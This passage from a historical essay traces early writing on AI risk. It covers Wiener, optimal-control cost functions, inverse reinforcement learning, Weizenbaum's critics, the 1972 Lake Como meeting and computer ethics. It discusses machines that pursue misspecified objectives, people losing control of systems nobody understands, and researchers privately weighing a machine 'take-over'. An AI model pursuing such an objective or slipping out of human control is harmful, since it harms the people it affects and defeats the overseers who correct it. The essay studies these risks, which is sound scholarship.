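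The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in is true only in the sense that the output follows from what was put in, which makes nobody safer if the programmer cannot predict that output. The rules of checkers determine the best move in every position, but someone who programs the rules does not know what those moves are. Samuel's program had to play many games to find good weights because Samuel could not write them down beforehand. The claim also does not answer Wiener's point about delay, because he had granted that people might eventually understand a machine.

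Samuel conceded most of what Wiener's argument needed when he allowed for "subsidiary intentions". Nobody intended Weld and Etzioni's software agent to delete irreplaceable documents, but the agent derived that step from a person's intention, using rules a person wrote. A specification "in advance" is also not the same as an intention, so Wiener told people to check it.

Samuel's description also fits hand-written programs better than systems that learn their goals. The agent that kept going to the coin's old location learned a goal that no programmer had specified.

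Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper of Wiener's. In them, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified", since computers had contributed a great deal to human progress. But Wiener had never denied that computers would be useful. Twenty years without a disaster are also little evidence about machines far more capable than those in use at the time, much as the Therac-25's early record was little evidence about the conditions in which it failed.

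In the same comments, Samuel agreed with Wiener's 1952 statement that machines were dangerous because they were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had a will of their own. Wiener's 1960 argument requires only such shortcomings, since a badly chosen purpose is one of them. The two men mostly agreed about the source of the danger but disagreed about how serious it was. Samuel pointed to a good record but gave no argument that it would last.

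### Writing a purpose as a formula

Wiener told people to be sure of a machine's purpose but did not say how to write one down. Engineers who worked on optimal control had a method. They defined a cost, a single number that measures how badly a system performs, and looked for the controller that made it as small as possible. Let x be the system's distance from its target and u the controller's effort. A common choice is the quadratic cost:

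J = ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt

The integral adds up the cost over time. The weight q is the penalty for error, and r is the penalty for effort. If q is large compared with r, the best controller reacts strongly to small errors.

In optimal control, someone still has to choose the weights in the function that measures performance. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, described designers who tried one set of weights after another until the result looked good. The real standard was therefore the designer's judgment, which the function only recorded. They wrote that the theory left the engineer to define the best performance mathematically, "an obligation he can only imperfectly fulfill", and doubted that a single number could express what people want from even fairly simple systems. Nine years later, Casti (1974), in *A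 Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, still described choosing this function as a common problem for designers.

Suppose, for example, that x grows unless the controller acts, according to dx/dt = x + u, and that the designer forgets to penalise error, so q = 0. The objective then penalises only effort, so the best controller does nothing and gets a perfect score while x grows without limit. A more powerful optimisation method would not help, because no controller can score better.

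Obermayer and Muckler knew that the right choice of cost function could make even an unstable system "optimum". They treated this case as trivial and excluded it by considering only definitions that control engineers would find sensible. That is reasonable for designing an autopilot, but it relies on an engineer recognising a bad definition before anyone uses it.

### Working back from behaviour to purpose

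In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman started with a controller and asked which objective functions it would be optimal for, reversing the usual problem of finding the best controller for a given objective function. Bellman and Kalaba had asked a similar question in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963) and answered it for some simple cases.

The simplest version has one variable. Suppose that the system follows dx/dt = ax + bu, with b greater than zero, and that the controller always sets u = −kx, so it pushes back in proportion to the error. The constants a and b describe the system, and k is the strength of the controller's response. For a quadratic cost, no other kind of controller does better than the best one of this form, so it is enough to compare values of k:

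1. With u = −kx, the equation becomes dx/dt = −(bk − a)x. The error shrinks to zero if bk is greater than a.
2. If x starts at 1, the total cost is J = (q + rk²) / 2(bk − a).
3. At the lowest cost, a small change in k makes no difference, which requires 2rk(bk − a) = b(q + rk²).
4. Rearranging gives q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

Anyone who knows a and b and observes k can therefore calculate the ratio of the weights. For a = b = 1, the table lists this ratio, along with the total squared error and total squared effort when x starts at 1.

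| k | Total squared error | Total squared effort | q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

The controller with k = 3 is the best one for somebody who cares three times as much about squared error as about squared effort. The controller with k = 1.5 is stable, since it also brings the error to zero, but it is not the best for any nonnegative weights on squared error and squared effort. The table shows that it uses as much effort as k = 3 and leaves four times the error, while k = 2 uses less effort and leaves less error. The ratio of error weight to effort weight implied by k = 1.5 is negative, which would mean that the designer wanted error.

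Kalman found that, for systems with a single control variable, a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. The return difference measures how much feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's parts. In the example, its absolute value for very slow changes is 2 when k = 3, so feedback halves the effect of a slightly wrong component. When k = 1.5, the value is 0.5, so feedback doubles the effect.

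### Two purposes, one behaviour

The calculation gives the ratio q/r but not the individual weights. A controller with k = 3 fits both q = 3 with r = 1 and q = 300 with r = 100. This ambiguity is harmless because, in any system, multiplying the whole cost function by 100 doesn't change which controller is best.

Other kinds of ambiguity are more serious. The cost ∫ (u + 3x)² dt is zero whenever u = −3x, so k = 3 is the best choice for this cost too. It describes a controller that simply follows a rule, whereas the cost with q = 3 and r = 1 describes one that weighs error against effort. An observer could not tell the two controllers apart while a = b = 1. If a changes to 2, the best k for the second cost rises to about 4.65, while the rule-following controller keeps k = 3.

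This is a problem for anyone who hopes to satisfy Wiener's condition by observing a machine. Two machines with different purposes can behave identically until circumstances change, and by then it may be too late to correct them.

Obermayer and Muckler ran into related difficulties when they applied the inverse method to people. Earlier researchers had fitted equations to the movements of operators who used a control to cancel an error on a display. Obermayer and Muckler asked which cost function those operators were minimising. They had to set the weight on effort to 1, as in the ratio above. Even then, for a system with n variables, they could solve for only n of the weights on error, so they assumed the others were zero. With three variables, the data determined only three of the six weights on error.

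In one set of eight models, one of the three calculated weights was always negative. Taken literally, this means that the operators wanted part of the error to increase. Obermayer and Muckler suggested, more plausibly, that the operators might have been minimising something other than a quadratic cost, such as the absolute size of the error, or responding to information that the fitted equations left out. In one case, adding the missing information made the negative weight disappear. The data were also limited, usually to one subject per condition. Still, the study shows that conclusions about what people want can depend heavily on assumptions about what they notice and what kinds of purpose they might have.

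AI researchers took up the same question as inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward function from observed actions. They found that a large set of reward functions could explain the same behaviour, a problem they called "degeneracy". For example, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

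Among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a definite answer that a computer can find efficiently, but it is a convenient assumption, not evidence about the true reward. They proposed using the method to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is maximising. Russell also co-wrote the textbook that Yudkowsky mentioned in his footnote, so this work was not far outside the area Yudkowsky searched.

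Observing behaviour in more than one setting can help identify an agent's objective. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their choices. It shows which rewards lead to a given behaviour, and when observations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine that reward. In the example with k = 3, changing a from 1 to 2 was enough to separate the two costs. But an observer may not be able to test a dangerous machine in the circumstances that matter most, as Borning pointed out about warning systems.

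### Controllers that adjust themselves

The engineering counterpart of Wiener's learning machine is an adaptive controller, which changes settings such as k while it runs. This is useful when engineers don't know a and b exactly, or when these values change over time, as they do when an aircraft burns fuel. By about 1980, engineers had proved that some of these controllers were stable.

Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1982, and in a longer paper in 1985, that such a controller could still fail if the real system had dynamics the model left out, such as a small, fast vibration. The controller might respond to the unexplained part of the error by raising its own settings until the whole system became unstable. The proofs were correct, but they applied to the model, not to the real system, a limitation Smith also pointed out in proofs about software.

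This failure differs from the one Wiener described. The controller had the right target but an incomplete model of the system, so better information would have fixed the problem. The failure still supports his view that people may not foresee what a machine that changes its own settings will do, even when they wrote every rule it follows.

### The mathematics without the catastrophe

The engineers do much worse than Wiener on the four tests. Kalman's controllers are AI only on the widest definition, although Ng and Russell's agents qualify on a narrower one. Their work is about objectives, so it addresses the subject of the second test more exactly than anything Wiener wrote, but it does not explain how an objective could cause harm. It also does not discuss global harm or connect it with AI. Rohrs and colleagues studied failures caused by a bad model rather than by the objective.

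None of these works meets the strict definition, and most don't meet the middle one, which requires an argument about harm. Obermayer and Muckler come closest. They recognised that a system could be optimal by its stated measure and still be unstable, and noted that instability would be disastrous. Their point applies to any optimiser, however capable. In Merton's terms it is an anticipation, but they mentioned the case only to exclude it.

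A scholar in 2006 could nevertheless have learned more about objectives from control engineers than from most writers on superintelligence. The engineers had a precise way to state a purpose, had shown that a perfect score could accompany a terrible result, and had explained why a machine's objective often can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. Wiener gave the reason to worry about this in an article available to anyone with access to *Science*. The scholar would still have had to connect Wiener's warning about war with the engineers' formulas, because neither source contained both.

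## Weizenbaum and the critics of automation

Wiener wanted people to choose a machine's purpose more carefully. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought people should keep some tasks away from computers, however well the computers performed them. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) became a bestseller and drew angry replies from other AI researchers. The book is a good test of Yudkowsky's statement because it was a major work on the dangers of AI by any ordinary standard, and AI researchers of the time knew it well.

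### A program that people confided in

Weizenbaum described his program ELIZA in a 1966 paper. It carried on typed conversations in English, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements back into questions. It worked roughly like this:

1. The program searched each sentence for keywords, such as "I am" or "mother", and picked the one that the script ranked highest.
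2. It split the sentence around the keyword and changed words such as "my" to "your".
3. It put one of the pieces into a ready-made reply.
4. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the person had typed earlier.

Somebody who typed "I am worried about my brother" might get the reply "How long have you been worried about your brother?" The reply looks attentive, but the program would have treated a nonsense word in place of "worried" the same way.

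The reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture slide, lists three: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview for MIT's student newspaper, reported that these reactions moved him to write the book. They are anecdotes, and he did not count how many users were fooled, but they show that people may trust a program far more than its abilities justify, even when it isn't designed to win their trust.

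### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes deciding as a computation that somebody could eventually program, whereas choosing depends on judgment, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. For example, a program could set a prison sentence by looking up the offence and adding time for earlier convictions, but a judge who shortens the sentence out of compassion has made a choice.

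Weizenbaum held this view even though he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, a statement from his book that he quoted in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). He thought a computer's intelligence would always be "alien" to some human affairs because it would learn about the world through different experiences from a human being's.

This is close to a later worry about alignment that a very capable machine might not share human concerns. But Weizenbaum drew the moral conclusion that people should not hand those affairs to computers, and did not predict what an alien intelligence would do if they did.

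Psychotherapy was one of Weizenbaum's main examples. He compared computer therapy to lobotomy, which had "cured" some mental disorders but done the patient terrible harm. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. This objection would have applied even if their symptoms improved.

Weizenbaum named two kinds of application to avoid. The first, which he called "obscene", included connecting an animal's brain to a computer and using a computer to replace human respect, understanding or love. The second covered applications whose side effects people could neither fully foresee nor reverse. He thought nobody should develop these without great care, especially if the need was not pressing or people could meet it another way.

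Weizenbaum's second rule is more useful for thinking about AI catastrophe because it doesn't depend on anybody's sense of disgust. It applies whenever a mistake would be permanent, and many later writers think a mistake with superintelligence would be permanent. Weizenbaum's example was speech recognition.

### Programs that nobody understands

Wiener had worried that people would understand a fast machine's actions too late, and Weizenbaum thought that in some cases they might never understand them. Many programmers work on a large program over the years, each adding parts to fit what is already there. Eventually the people who wrote the early parts leave, and nobody knows how the whole program works.

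He argued that such a program is very hard to change, because any substantial change might stop it working and nobody can tell in advance which changes are safe. So people add to it instead. Its rules become permanent even though nobody can list them all, and people rely on it more as it grows.

Suppose a benefits office has used the same program for 20 years, and the program rejects a widow's claim. The clerk says the computer made the decision. The programmer says he only maintains the code, and the manager says the clerk followed the correct procedure. All three may be telling the truth, but nobody takes responsibility for the refusal or can explain it to the widow.

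The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is opaque in a different way. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* points out that somebody may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. Better records would help the benefits office but might not help here, because the difficulty is the amount of calculation behind each move.

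Lederberg (1976), a geneticist at Stanford, agreed with part of this in a review for the New York Times. He doubted that programs written out in every detail could solve some of the more complex problems, and favoured letting programs grow from a starting point that people had designed. But he warned that such a program would be an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", and that nobody should trust it just because its designers were clever.

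Lederberg's test is sensible for a program that people can watch for a long time while its mistakes do little harm, but not for a nuclear command system, for the reasons Borning gave. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) also trusted experience, expecting it to correct people who relied too heavily on expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. That depends on somebody noticing the errors while it is still possible to correct them.

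### Computers in Vietnam

Weizenbaum's strongest examples of lost responsibility came from the Vietnam War. He wrote that officers chose which villages to bomb using computers whose inner workings they knew nothing about. The computers also helped determine which areas had enough enemy fighters to become free-fire zones, where soldiers could shoot at almost anyone.

A second example was the secret bombing of Cambodia. Officials had the Pentagon's computers turn genuine reports of air strikes into false ones, and some senior officials believed the false reports because they came from a computer. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said officials had become "slaves" to the machines. Weizenbaum took the remark seriously, but it is also a convenient excuse, since people had ordered the deception.

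Weizenbaum was concerned with officers who acted on the computers' results without understanding or questioning them. He did not argue in either case that the computers had the wrong objective, although a program that correctly applied a bad rule for choosing villages would be a good example of the specification problem.

In another story, as summarised in University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum used the story to attack what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of treating every question as a technical problem about means. The scientists had a humane goal, and a technical proposal may have had a better chance of persuading the government, but he objected that they had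 turned a question about whether to do something into one about how to do it.

Weizenbaum also objected to research on speech recognition. He wrote that its main sponsor saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield", and he expected governments to use it for surveillance too. In 1985 he told ben-Aaron that the computer was "the beating heart" of virtually every modern military system except the foot soldier.

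### An unreasonable book

McCarthy, who later proposed his own organisation under the name of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, reviewed the book as *An Unreasonable Book*. He called it moralistic and incoherent. In the version that Weizenbaum answered in April 1976, McCarthy found five main points in it:

- computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans;
- there are tasks that people should not program computers to do;
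- science has led people to a wrong view of the world and of life;
- science is not the only or even the main source of knowledge;
- certain people and institutions are bad.

Weizenbaum accepted only the second as a main point of the book. He denied having written the first, and said that if the book had one main point, it was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it. He was also angry that McCarthy had traced his views to "new left" politics.

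Two days later, McCarthy (1976) had turned the response into *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. In it, he conceded that much everyday knowledge does not come from science and agreed to remove the sentence about the new left unless he could make its meaning clearer. But he did not withdraw his main objections.

McCarthy objected that Weizenbaum blamed reason for mistakes in the assumptions. If the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, McCarthy wrote, people should criticise the assumptions. This is a good answer to a general attack on rationality, and it is close to Leveson's later argument about flawed requirements. It is a weaker answer to Weizenbaum's point about opacity, because people can't criticise assumptions they can no longer find in the program.

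McCarthy's objection to the word "obscenity" was stronger. He asked how a graduate student in AI could be sure they weren't guilty of it. He feared that vague moral rules would give other people the power to approve or forbid research. In his replies, Weizenbaum did not give a rule that a student could apply. But a vague rule can still cover clear cases, and the vagueness doesn't affect his warning about irreversible effects.

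They also disagreed about whether a lack of human experience makes a computer's intelligence alien. McCarthy cited people who can neither see nor hear but develop much the same view of the world as everyone else, which shows that a mind can do without much ordinary experience. But such people still have human bodies and needs, and other people bring them up, so the example is weak evidence about a machine that has none of these.

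The part of *An Unreasonable Book* most relevant to AI catastrophe comes near the end and has little to do with Weizenbaum. McCarthy asked what motives intelligent machines would have, and answered that they would have whatever motives people chose to give them. He advised their builders to start with machines that only answered questions, and to ask them for the full consequences of different actions, not just for a way to reach a fixed goal whatever the side effects.

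McCarthy thus recognised the specification problem in a review written to defend AI. He did not develop the point or suggest that the side effects could be catastrophic. His advice also assumes that the machine would report the consequences honestly, as does Good's later suggestion to ask a machine about ethics.

Other reviewers were less hostile. Buchanan, at Stanford, wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from the challenge to sharpen their moral standards. Benjamin Kuipers, at MIT, described the book's good points in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), though he thought its harsh accusations against AI researchers obscured them. By September, according to Lederberg, people had already discussed the reviews widely over computer networks.

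Some of the confusion was Weizenbaum's fault. Lederberg read him as predicting that machines would never imitate human creative imagination to any significant degree, although the book put no general limit on their intelligence. McCarthy complained that many of the book's assertions came with counter-assertions. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), who reread it more than 40 years later, similarly called its argument sweeping, contradictory and even backward-looking.

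### Ten men on Lake Como

Histories of AI often present Weizenbaum as a lone dissenter opposed by a united profession. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) challenges this picture using archival records of a 1972 conference. Ten men, mostly AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. McCarthy was among them, contrary to a later account that he had refused to go.

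Donald Michie, who directed AI research at Edinburgh, organised the meeting. In his early letters to the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for it, he described its subject as possible threats to humanity, including unemployment, damage to people's self-image and military dangers. In a questionnaire, he asked participants when machines would approach adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'". He later sent the same questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists.

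Cordell Green, a Stanford researcher, drew up an outline of the discussion. Its list of risks included:

- loss of freedom as people transferred decisions to machines;
- loss of control because people could not understand complex systems;
- automatic systems that ran cities with no regard for human values;
- help for political megalomaniacs;
- "cut-throat" international competition in machine intelligence.

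The first two are close to Weizenbaum's main arguments. The group listed them four years before his book, though not wholly independently of him, because Michie had included Weizenbaum's 1972 paper *On the impact of the computer on society* in the conference reading.

Michie also included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. He and Good had been close friends at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. But Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article, so a conference on the dangers of intelligent machines missed one of the best short statements of the danger only 12 years after it appeared. Powell thinks Michie mostly chose work from his own circle, and this is direct evidence of the narrow searching that Yudkowsky's critics suspect.

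The conference produced very little. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and the group signed a conclusion that the field needed more time to develop. The group suggested some safeguards, such as more research on programs that could understand other programs, but no limits on its own work. In a planned speech, McCarthy argued that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies. Michie tried to arrange another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants.

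Powell doubts the claim that it was too early, because the participants were happy to make forecasts. Michie also had to defend his funding, since the mathematician James Lighthill was about to publish a government-commissioned report that was highly critical of Michie's field. Powell admits that further research is needed to show how strongly money and faith in AI influenced each participant. Even so, her evidence points to an interest in protecting research as an explanation alongside the taboo that Yudkowsky suggested. It also shows that the taboo was incomplete, since leading researchers privately discussed a takeover by machines.

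Weizenbaum was still unusual. Michie opposed his book, accused him of "demagogy" and remained confident that science was on balance a force for good. The records show that AI researchers shared several of his worries, but not that many of them accepted his conclusion that they should refuse to do some work.

### Control lost without an enemy

Like Weizenbaum, Abbe Mowshowitz was a computer scientist and a critic outside the Como group. He published *The Conquest of Will* in the same year as Weizenbaum's book. He argued that organisations used computers to extend their control over people, and that this turned moral and political choices into technical ones, leaving individuals less able to exercise their own will. The title refers to human will, and his argument does not depend on machines having a will of their own.

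In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the wider fear that technology was out of control, and asked what people could mean by this when machines have no desires. One of his answers was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technical means they already have. For example, a city might build roads to its shops and later move the shops to suit the roads.

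A large technology also needs fuel, spare parts, trained staff and reliable customers. People who depend on it have good reasons to supply whatever it needs, and each step may be sensible even if nobody would have chosen the result. Unlike Good's story about the power supply, Winner's argument doesn't assume a clever machine, because people will keep the system running themselves.

Winner proposed that people should sometimes dismantle or disconnect a technology to find out how much they depend on it, which he called "epistemological Luddism". This could work for a single office or town, but it would be dangerous for a power grid or a hospital, where people most need to know how dependent they are.

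### Whether a slow loss of control counts

None of these three books meets the strict definition of writing on AI catastrophe. Weizenbaum wrote about AI, but he attributed the harm mainly to people giving up their judgment, and he did not argue that it would be a global catastrophe. Mowshowitz wrote about organisations that use computers, and Winner about technology in general. The list from Lake Como comes closer because it includes a city system that disregards human values, which could be pursuing the wrong objective, and a takeover, which would be global. But no argument connects its topics, so in Merton's terms it is only an adumbration.

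Weizenbaum anticipated two important parts of later writing on AI catastrophe. He explained how people can come to depend on programs that nobody understands, and how this makes the programs hard to correct and leaves nobody responsible for what they do. He did not forecast superintelligence or describe a machine that seeks power or resists correction. His objection to giving computers certain tasks was moral, and it would have applied even to a perfectly obedient machine.

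The best argument for counting these books anyway is that some researchers now regard a gradual loss of human control as an AI catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace people in the economy, culture and government a little at a time. These institutions serve human interests partly because they need human workers, customers and citizens, so they might stop once they no longer need people. The loss could become permanent without any machine planning to seize power. Critch and Russell's automated companies and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk are similar ideas.

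If this counts as an AI catastrophe, the strict definition, which requires the harm to come from a machine's objective, is too narrow. Weizenbaum's book would then contain a substantial part of the argument 30 years before Yudkowsky's draft, and Winner's would explain why people might be unable to turn back. Yudkowsky's statement that there were no major works would be harder to defend.

But neither author made the whole argument. Weizenbaum's officers relied on programs they did not understand, yet the army still needed the officers, and it could have stopped using the programs. He did not consider machines that could do almost all human work, which would make people unnecessary to their own institutions. Winner explained how dependence grows, but he was writing about roads and power grids as much as computers. A reader in 2006 could have built the later argument from their books, but would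 have had to add the reason the loss might be permanent and worldwide.

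## Computer ethics

While Weizenbaum criticised computing from within, a few philosophers established computer ethics as an academic subject, to study the harm that people might do with computers. It is an obvious place to look for early writing on AI catastrophe, because the people working in it were searching for problems of this kind.

Walter Maner coined the term "computer ethics" in the 1970s for the use of ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, to settle cases involving computers. He thought computers created wholly new moral problems. Deborah Johnson, who wrote the first textbook on the subject in 1985, thought they only gave a "new twist" to familiar ones. For example, someone who copies a program without paying takes something without depriving its owner of it. One could call this a new problem or an old question about property with a twist.

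Johnson also edited an anthology that year with John Snapper. According to Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020), it opens with eight pieces on codes of conduct, six of which present the codes of computing associations. Most of the next part is about legal liability. Only the last article there, by the philosopher James Moor, goes further, asking whether there are decisions computers should not make.

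In October 1985, the journal *Metaphilosophy* published a special issue on computer ethics. Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, reports that its editor expected the central question to be computers replacing people, particularly in tasks that require judgment. Weizenbaum had written about this too, but other topics soon displaced it.

### Moor on policy vacuums

The special issue included *What Is Computer Ethics?* (Moor, 1985), which won the journal's essay competition and gave the field its most influential definition. Moor argued that computers let people do things they could not do before, often without an adequate policy on whether or how to do them. He called this gap a "policy vacuum" and thought the main task of computer ethics was to fill such gaps.

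People may also lack the concepts they need to write a policy. Before lawmakers can protect programs from copying, they must decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, or a process, which patents cover. Moor left out cases in which computers matter only by accident, such as the theft of one from an office, which a familiar rule already forbids.

Moor expected many more policy vacuums because computers are "logically malleable", meaning they can do anything that people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. He thought people would first use computers for existing jobs and ask how well they did them, but that computers would later change the jobs themselves. In the last presidential election before Moor wrote, American television networks had used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more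 than half the states. People now had to ask what a fair election was, as well as how efficiently computers counted votes.

AI catastrophe fits Moor's definition of computer ethics well, since nobody had a policy for machines more intelligent than people and the concepts were muddled. But Moor did not mention such machines, so his definition shows only that the subject was within the field's scope.

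### What the user cannot see

Moor's other argument for the field, which did not depend on any forecast, was that people usually see what goes into a computer and what comes out, but not what happens in between. He thought this could hide deliberate abuse, a programmer's values or a calculation too large to check.

His standard example of abuse is a bank programmer who noticed that interest calculations left over fractions of a cent and had the computer pay them into his own account.

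Programmers can build hidden values into a program without bad intentions. Moor compared a programmer to a builder, who must make many choices because different houses can satisfy the same specification. American Airlines' reservation program sometimes suggested one of the company's own flights when a better one was available. But even a programmer who wants to be fair has to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically and how many flights to show at once.

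Programmers may not notice such choices. The operators at Three Mile Island faced independent malfunctions at the same time, but the simulator they had trained on could produce simultaneous malfunctions only if they depended on one another.

Moor's point is close to Smith's, made in the same year, that a program can satisfy its specification in ways nobody wanted. But in Moor's examples a person makes the choice, knowingly or not, and someone who studied the program could find it. Moor did not consider a machine that searches for its own way to meet a specification, which would make many of these choices itself.

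Moor's example of a calculation too large to check was a 1976 proof by mathematicians at the University of Illinois. They showed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring areas match. They broke the problem into thousands of cases and had computers work through them for more than 1,000 hours. A person could examine any part of the calculation but not all of it. As with Deep Blue, people could understand the program but not follow its calculations, and he expected supercomputers to make this problem worse.

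### Four sentences on nuclear weapons

Moor thought that trust in such calculations became a serious ethical issue as the consequences grew, and his example was nuclear war. In four sentences, he wrote that the military used computers to help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The computers were fallible, and there might be no time to confirm their assessment, but deciding without them might be even more fallible and more dangerous. He ended by asking, "What should be our policy about trusting invisible calculations?"

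He did not answer the question. He suggested that computers could help by finding and displaying hidden information, but added that people don't always know where to direct the computers. The essay ends one paragraph later.

The dilemma is real, and launch-on-warning is one possible answer to it. But Moor saw the danger in computers' mistakes, not their objectives. The size of the calculation also wasn't the problem with the failed chip or the misread moonrise. His argument applies better to later machines and, like Bainbridge's, gets stronger as they become more capable.

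Philosophers could have found a much fuller treatment of the nuclear danger in Borning's article. At least one philosopher, Fetzer, listed it in his references in *Computer Reliability and Public Policy*.

### What the field mostly discussed

In 1985, the issues in computer ethics included the replacement of people by computers, privacy, computer crime, ownership of programs and responsibility for errors. Stahl found nearly the same list in a 2001 encyclopedia entry by Terrell Bynum, with additions such as globalisation. A survey published in 2016 also suggested that the topics had stayed largely the same.

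Between 2003 and 2009, the years around Yudkowsky's search, 12 journals and three volumes of conference proceedings published 1,027 articles on computer and information ethics or closely related subjects. A program identified phrases that occurred at least six times in the articles' titles and abstracts. Analysts selected 400 of these as key terms, and the program grouped the terms that tended to appear in the same articles. The three resulting groups centred on privacy, ethics and the Internet. The ethics group included the terms artificial intelligence and robots, and a small, separate cluster concerned whether artificial agents could be moral agents. AI catastrophe was not among the leading topics.

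These figures are good evidence of what the field cared about, but weak evidence that nobody mentioned a catastrophe. The analysis left out books and could not detect a passage in the middle of an article. It would have missed Moor's four sentences on nuclear weapons even if he had published them in 2005.

Interest in superintelligence grew less than one might expect when AI became fashionable. In 2021, Stahl wrote that people still disputed how much attention the topic deserved, and that it was not prominent in policy discussions.

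Poor funding and career prospects may explain part of the neglect, at least among computer scientists. In *Computing, research, and war*, teachers at the University of California, Irvine, who had started an undergraduate course on military computing in 1987, complained that there was little money for research on the subject and that computer scientists who pursued such questions had difficulty finding jobs and getting promoted. They were describing their own situation, and philosophers may have had more freedom.

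Computer ethicists knew of Wiener's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* credits his books with raising many of the field's topics, including unemployment, security and robot ethics. *Computer Ethics*, an anthology, reprints, near the front, his 1960 article on machines that learn. It also includes an article from 2004, so it may have come out too late for somebody searching in January 2006.

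### Four issues for AI in 1988

Some authors wrote specifically about the social effects of AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a technical report from the University of British Columbia, Rosenberg (1988) selected four issues: work, privacy, decision-making and social organisation.

Under work and social organisation, Rosenberg asked what would happen if machines produced most goods and services. Other authors had promised a life of leisure, but he thought they had not explained how people without wages would share in the wealth. Under privacy, he worried about governments comparing sets of records to find, for example, somebody who had sold land while collecting unemployment insurance. He thought such searches tended to presume guilt and that AI would encourage more of them.

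His section on decision-making comes closest to AI catastrophe. It includes a paragraph on missile defence, and earlier in the report he listed evaluating a possible nuclear attack among the uses of AI. But his main example of a failure was a terrible accident, not a global one. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian passenger plane after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter, even though the ship had the most sophisticated electronics available.

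Rosenberg also described novels by Jack Williamson and Jack Chalker in which computers take their mission of protecting humanity from itself so literally that "life loses all its challenge". This description connects AI, a badly specified objective and the fate of humanity, as Clarke's account of Asimov's novels did five years later. But Rosenberg called this the science fiction version of the problem and said only that it raised interesting questions. He drew the milder conclusion that AI would speed up a decline in human decision-making.

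He was inconsistent about how large a change AI would bring. In his introduction, he wrote that it would be "a qualitative break with the past" if it realised its potential. In his conclusions, he saw no reason to expect a sharp break if AI was a natural continuation of earlier technology, and noted that unemployment was still relatively low 200 years after the Industrial Revolution began. This is a reasonable argument about jobs, but not a reason to think that a powerful machine carrying out its mission literally would be harmless.

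### A theologian on artificial persons

LaChat's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986) looks like a better candidate for an exception, because it is about machines with minds like ours. LaChat worked at a Methodist theological school in Ohio, and the article appeared in AI Magazine, a publication for AI researchers.

LaChat also reported a gap in the literature. He wrote that only fiction had seriously addressed the moral questions about building an artificial person, and that technical experts and ethicists had largely ignored them. The questions he meant were mostly about harm to the machine. He treated building it as an experiment on a person and applied the rules of medical research, which are strictest when an experiment does not benefit its subject. The experiment could hardly be a treatment for the machine, since the machine would not exist beforehand. He concluded that building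 such a machine was "prima facie immoral", though it might become legitimate if its makers could guarantee it a sound start in life.

He then used the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights to ask what the machine would be entitled to. Its ban on slavery was an obvious difficulty, because people build robots to serve them. A reader's reply, printed under *Letters*, retold *Frankenstein* as relevant to the subject and stressed that the creature could suffer.

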